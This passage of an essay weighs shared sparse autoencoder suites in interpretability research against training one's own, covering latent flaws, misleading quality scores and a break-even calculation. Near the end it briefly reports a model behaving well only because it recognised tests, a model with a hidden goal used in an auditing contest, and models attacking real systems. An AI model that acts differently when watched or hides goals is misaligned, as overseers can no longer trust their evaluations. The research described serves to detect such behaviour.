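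If a researcher switches off the *A + B* latent, the reconstruction contains a −*B* that the model never produced, and the model's predictions get much worse. The latent therefore ranks among the most important in the dictionary, though it is an accident of one training run. The researchers trained several SAEs on each of ten models and looked for each latent's match in another run. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. Removing only the part of a latent that lies outside *A* caused 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models where they tested this.

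Ten papers that ranked the latents of one such SAE would all find the same important latents and appear to confirm one another. Researchers often rank latents this way when they use them to trace circuits or to find what a classifier wrongly relies on.

The older L1 penalty largely prevents the problem because it penalises large values, and slanted latents need larger values than a single latent along *A* does. In SAEs with that penalty, at least 95% of the top 50 latents recurred in every model tested. The TopK and JumpReLU designs in recent suites do not penalise large values.

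The same large activations also inflate a standard quality score. Let *w* be the share of the variance along *A*. The fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained (FVU) splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{A} + (1 - w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{rest}$$

If *w* is 99.9% and the SAE reproduces *A* almost perfectly but misses a third of everything else, it misses about 0.001 × 0.33, or 0.03%, of the total variance, so it appears to explain 99.97%. One of the SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B came close to this, explaining 99.96% overall while missing 33% of the variance outside *A*.

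This affects some released suites much more than others. At the median, the error outside *A* was only 2% to 5% higher than the reported total in the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. It was 2.1 times as high in Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 times as high in Qwen-Scope. The Qwen team had excluded extremely large activations from training but hadn't published the cutoff. When the researchers tried three cutoffs, each removed about 0.8% of activations and brought the ratio down to about 1.03. A user who didn't know to exclude these activations would misjudge how well Qwen-Scope's SAEs work.

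Users can repair the ranking without retraining by leaving out latents that point even slightly along *A*. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred in other runs. Someone had to train many SAEs to discover the repair, but now anyone can apply it. The problem barely affects the first suite's Gemma 2 models, so it probably doesn't affect the steering studies above.

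Some flaws in a shared dictionary would occur even if researchers trained their own. Training separate dictionaries protects against the accidents of one run or one group's poor choice of text, but not against a fault in the method they all use. Chanin and colleagues found the holes known as feature absorption both in Gemma Scope and in SAEs they trained themselves. Without a release, many papers would have had the same holes, and fewer people would have looked for them.

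Using dictionaries from several producers gives some protection, because a finding that holds in all of them is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), for example, covers Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs from Google DeepMind, Llama Scope and EleutherAI. A benchmark score offers less protection. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", includes one set of results for Gemma 2 2B in which SAEs trained on a tenth of the data scored 0.813 on a classification test, compared with 0.807 for the full-data SAE.

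Loading software can spread errors as well. The library that Luo and colleagues used did not apply the scaling that Llama Scope requires, and without it the latents' values were useless. They noticed the problem, wrote their own loading code and described the steps. Another user might have blamed the SAEs or the method for the bad values.

### A break-even example

Some invented numbers show how much time a flaw would have to waste to cancel the time saved. Suppose 200 projects download a suite and each saves three weeks, or 600 weeks in all. One flaw in the suite affects 120 of the projects. Suppose also that the release has reduced researchers' knowledge of how to train these models, which makes it 30 percentage points more likely that nobody notices the flaw in time. On average, that adds 0.3 × 120 = 36 harmed projects. The release wastes more time than it saves only if each of those 36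 projects loses more than 600 ÷ 36, or about 17 weeks.

In general, if *N* projects save *s* weeks each, a flaw touches *m* of them, and the extra chance of missing it is *Δp*, the break-even waste per harmed project is

$$w^{*} = \frac{N s}{m\,\Delta p}$$

Seventeen weeks is longer than many projects last, so with these numbers the release has a large net benefit. But the result depends heavily on the inputs, as these variations show.

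| Change to the example | Weeks saved | Extra projects harmed, on average | Break-even waste per harmed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 36 | 17 weeks |
| Thinner know-how adds 10 points, not 30 | 600 | 12 | 50 weeks |
| Each project saves one week | 200 | 36 | 6 weeks |
| Only 50 projects would have trained their own | 150 | 36 | 4 weeks |
| Three separate flaws of this kind | 600 | 108 | 6 weeks |
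| One week saved and three flaws | 200 | 108 | 2 weeks |

The bottom rows could be realistic. A small SAE for a familiar model takes hours to train, so for some projects the time saved may be closer to one week than three. Researchers have also found several flaws in public dictionaries, and a project could easily lose six weeks to a latent that turned out to be an accident of training.

The 30 points are the most doubtful input. They represent the effect of know-how lost because of the release, and I expect the true figure to be lower because the evidence that people have stopped training is weak. A release also lets more people look at the same dictionary. If that makes flaws easier to notice, the figure could be negative, and the release would be better on both counts.

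The loss would also be all or nothing, because all 120 projects share the same flaw. If each harmed project wastes ten weeks, the average loss is 360 weeks, well below the 600 saved. But that average combines a 70% chance that the weaker know-how makes no difference with a 30% chance that it wastes 1,200 weeks, twice the saving.

The sum leaves out the studies that would not exist without the release, which are probably the largest part of its value. It also leaves out wrong conclusions that outlast the projects, for example when a company builds a safety monitor on a latent that doesn't represent what the company thinks it does. And it counts the three weeks spent on training entirely as lost time, although some researchers would have learned things that helped them later.

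A field can release a suite and still have some researchers train their own dictionaries. Suppose ten researchers each spend three weeks training dictionaries they could have downloaded, and this lowers the extra chance of missing the flaw from 30 percentage points to 10. The training takes 30 weeks in total and spares 24 projects on average, so it saves time overall if the flaw would waste more than 1.25 weeks per harmed project. With these invented numbers, releasing the suite and paying a few people to keep practising works better than doing either alone.

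### Whether the skill is still worth keeping

All of this assumes that researchers will keep using dictionaries. The results that led Google DeepMind to stop prioritizing basic SAE research give some reason to doubt that. Linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, including in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that were not in their training data. A probe limited to one SAE latent did much worse, and one that used about 20 latents learned the training examples but did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction lost relevant information.

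Other tests had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods matched SAEs at spotting false correlations and poor data, two uses that had looked promising. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this paper and the Google DeepMind study, so the results aren't fully independent. A post about the same research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is. If so, some of a skilled trainer's abilities, such as getting a slightly lower error at the same L0, may be worth little to users.

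Nanda still thinks SAEs are useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described a contest in which Anthropic researchers gave several teams a model with a hidden goal, and a team with SAEs won. Nanda added that an SAE takes a lot of compute to train but little to use, so researchers can train it once and reuse it many times. Producers give much the same reason for releasing suites.

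In the September 2025 guide for newcomers, Nanda wrote that the field was at the tail end of a fad for incremental SAE research, meaning small design changes and papers that merely showed SAEs could be applied to something. Nanda exempted circuit tracing, work that fixes basic flaws, such as Matryoshka SAEs, and the use of SAEs as one tool in a larger study. The first two still require people who can train dictionaries, because circuit tracing needs transcoders for each model and a new fix has to be trained before it can be tested.

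In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and six others announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives an example of what works. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in tests for misaligned behaviour because it recognised them as tests. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts that suggested a test and on prompts that suggested a real user. They could test the model properly again after subtracting this difference from its activations, which didn't require a dictionary.

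Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities too. It had focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including attacks on real computer systems.

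Anthropic still works on SAEs. In June 2026, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a new kind, the turn-averaged SAE, by researchers in its fellowship programme. But some of its newer tools are not dictionaries. One of these, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers from how small changes there affect what follows, averaged over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a better version, made by grouping the activations into clusters and mostly discarding the clusters that give poor readouts. They released the code, finished lenses and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, so users of this tool can also skip the clustering and filtering that make it work.

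Falling interest does not necessarily make the skill less valuable, because a suite works only for its own models, and models age. Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 listed the more advanced model family first among the improvements, because it should let researchers study more complex behaviour. The 2026 studies of steering and refusal still used Gemma 2, two generations behind Gemma 4, probably partly because good dictionaries existed for it. If the big producers make fewer suites, researchers who want to study a newer model will depend more on people outside those companies who can train a suite for it, as Chanin and Kruger have already done for Gemma 4.

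Garriga-Alonso makes a related case in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calling the turn away from SAEs an overcorrection. The post proposes changes to how SAEs learn, such as choosing latents by reinforcement learning or using earlier tokens to help pick them. Garriga-Alonso admits to not having benefited from SAEs in interpretability research so far. The case depends on what SAEs could become, and pursuing it requires training them.

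The counter-reply is that researchers should put their effort into the methods that work. A researcher can fit a linear probe for a new model in minutes, and if probes do the job better, the field doesn't need to keep people in practice at training dictionaries. Fields don't keep experts in every method they abandon. Cammarata's case for readable neurons, if it holds up, strengthens this argument. If dictionaries turn out to matter, researchers could relearn the basics in weeks.

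I find the counter-reply convincing for routine tuning and less so for diagnosis. Probes help only when a researcher knows what to look for, and a researcher who relearns the basics will not quickly be able to explain an unfamiliar failure. Some of the skill of diagnosing failures also carries over to other tools. For example, outliers distort dictionaries, and noisy tokens spoiled the average in the first Jacobian lens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ends by suggesting that researchers check other interpretability methods for similar distortion.

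Deciding to drop a method also takes skill in using it. When Google DeepMind's SAEs did worse than probes, the team could not tell at first whether the problem was the method or how it had trained the SAEs. It retrained them on chat data, which halved the gap, and only then concluded that SAEs were worse for this task. A team that could only download SAEs would have had to guess whether better training would close the gap.
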